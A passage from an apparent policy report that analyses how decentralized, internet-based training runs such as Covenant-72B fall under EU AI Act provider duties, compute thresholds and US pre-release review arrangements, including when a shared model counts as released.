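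The government would have a stronger legal case against a shared run, but much less practical power over it. Anthropic could withdraw its models within hours because it controlled access to them. If Covenant AI had received such a letter during training, it could have stopped its own work on the run, but participants abroad would have kept their copies of the weights. Commerce would have had to identify and notify the other participants individually, or publish a general rule. In a whitelisted run, the coordinator could at least give officials a list of participants.

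### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. This is the person or organization that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. How much computation the training took determines which duties are likely to apply:

| Threshold, in operations | What it triggers | Covenant-72B, about 4.8 × 10²³ |
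|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | European Commission guideline for what counts as a general-purpose model | 4.8 times the threshold |
| 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk under the EU AI Act | About 1/21 of the threshold |
| 10²⁶ | US license for closed weights under the 2025 rule, no longer enforced | About 1/208 of the threshold |

Covenant-72B therefore probably counts as a general-purpose model, while INTELLECT-1, at about 6 × 10²² operations, falls below the guideline. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply to models with public weights and a free and open-source license. Covenant-72B appears to qualify for this exemption, but a coordinator that kept its model closed would not, even if every participant had a copy.

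The Act's main safety duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk. They must test their models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. An open-source license doesn't remove these duties. If decentralized runs kept growing twentyfold a year, as Epoch AI measured up to 2025, one would cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations about a year after Covenant-72B.

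Dividing the work among many owners makes the total number of operations harder to see, though all of them still count toward the threshold. An average round of Covenant-72B had about 17 contributors, so each place in the round accounted for about 2.8 × 10²² operations, below even the lowest threshold. Kryś and colleagues warn that developers could deliberately split a run among cloud companies so that none of them notices its size. They call this compute structuring, and DiLoCo-type methods make it easier because the parts of the run rarely need to communicate.

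The duty to protect a model from theft is especially hard to reconcile with data parallelism. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample safety framework based mainly on the EU's code of practice. The framework calls for encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored access to them and guarding against insiders. This requirement doesn't apply to models less capable than some open-weight model already on the market, so every internet run so far would be exempt. But if an internet run produced a systemic-risk model more capable than any open one, its coordinator would have to protect the weights while sending them to every participant.

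Under the Commission's guidelines, when several parties develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator. Covenant AI published Covenant-72B under its own name, so it is the obvious candidate, even though strangers did much of the computing. A participant who only helps train the model would probably not be a provider.

If software on a blockchain coordinates the run and nobody publishes the result, there may be nobody who qualifies as the provider. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralized network might have no obvious point of accountability. Someone who finishes training a published checkpoint may also not count as a provider. The guidelines generally treat a person who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original computation. Annealing and fine-tuning Covenant-72B took 2.6%.

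### When a shared model is released

Most of the Act's duties apply once a model is on the EU market, meaning that someone has supplied it there for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. For a shared model, this could happen at three points:

1. A node in the EU first receives the weights. In a whitelisted run, this looks like ordinary development work, as if a company had sent files to a contractor. In a permissionless run, the case for calling it a release is stronger, because anyone in the EU could take the model and use it.
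2. The coordinator publishes a checkpoint. The Commission's guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as one way of putting it on the market. Covenant-72B passed 10²³ operations after about 229 billion tokens, so Checkpoint-Two, at 420 billion, may already have counted.
3. The coordinator publishes the finished model. This is the clearest case, but by then participants have had copies for months.

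The US arrangement for testing models before release depends even more on a single release date. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to advanced models before release. The White House has not published the framework, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it based on accounts from people who attended briefings. The review lasts up to 30 days. During that time, the developer is supposed to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) adds that officials want models that are nearly ready for launch, not early checkpoints.

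A data-parallel run could not meet these conditions, because every participant would have a copy of the nearly finished model. But the framework reportedly covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Models trained over the internet so far have been neither closed-source nor state of the art, and a coordinator that planned to publish its model would probably be exempt however capable the model was. It is unclear whether a model would count as closed-source if the coordinator planned to sell access to it while dozens of strangers had the weights.

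The government may also ask for more than a review. At officials' request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, and the administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. The executive order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that companies can hardly refuse such requests after what happened to Anthropic. A coordinator of a data-parallel run could agree to delay its own launch, but it could not limit the model to partners the government had chosen.

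Regulators can't test a pre-trained model before anyone outside the coordinator's control has a copy, because participants hold the weights from the start of the run, when they are still random numbers. Reinforcement learning leaves more room for testing. A coordinator that starts from a finished private model can have it tested before first sending it to the workers. It can also test each new version before sending it out, but the workers have to wait for the results.
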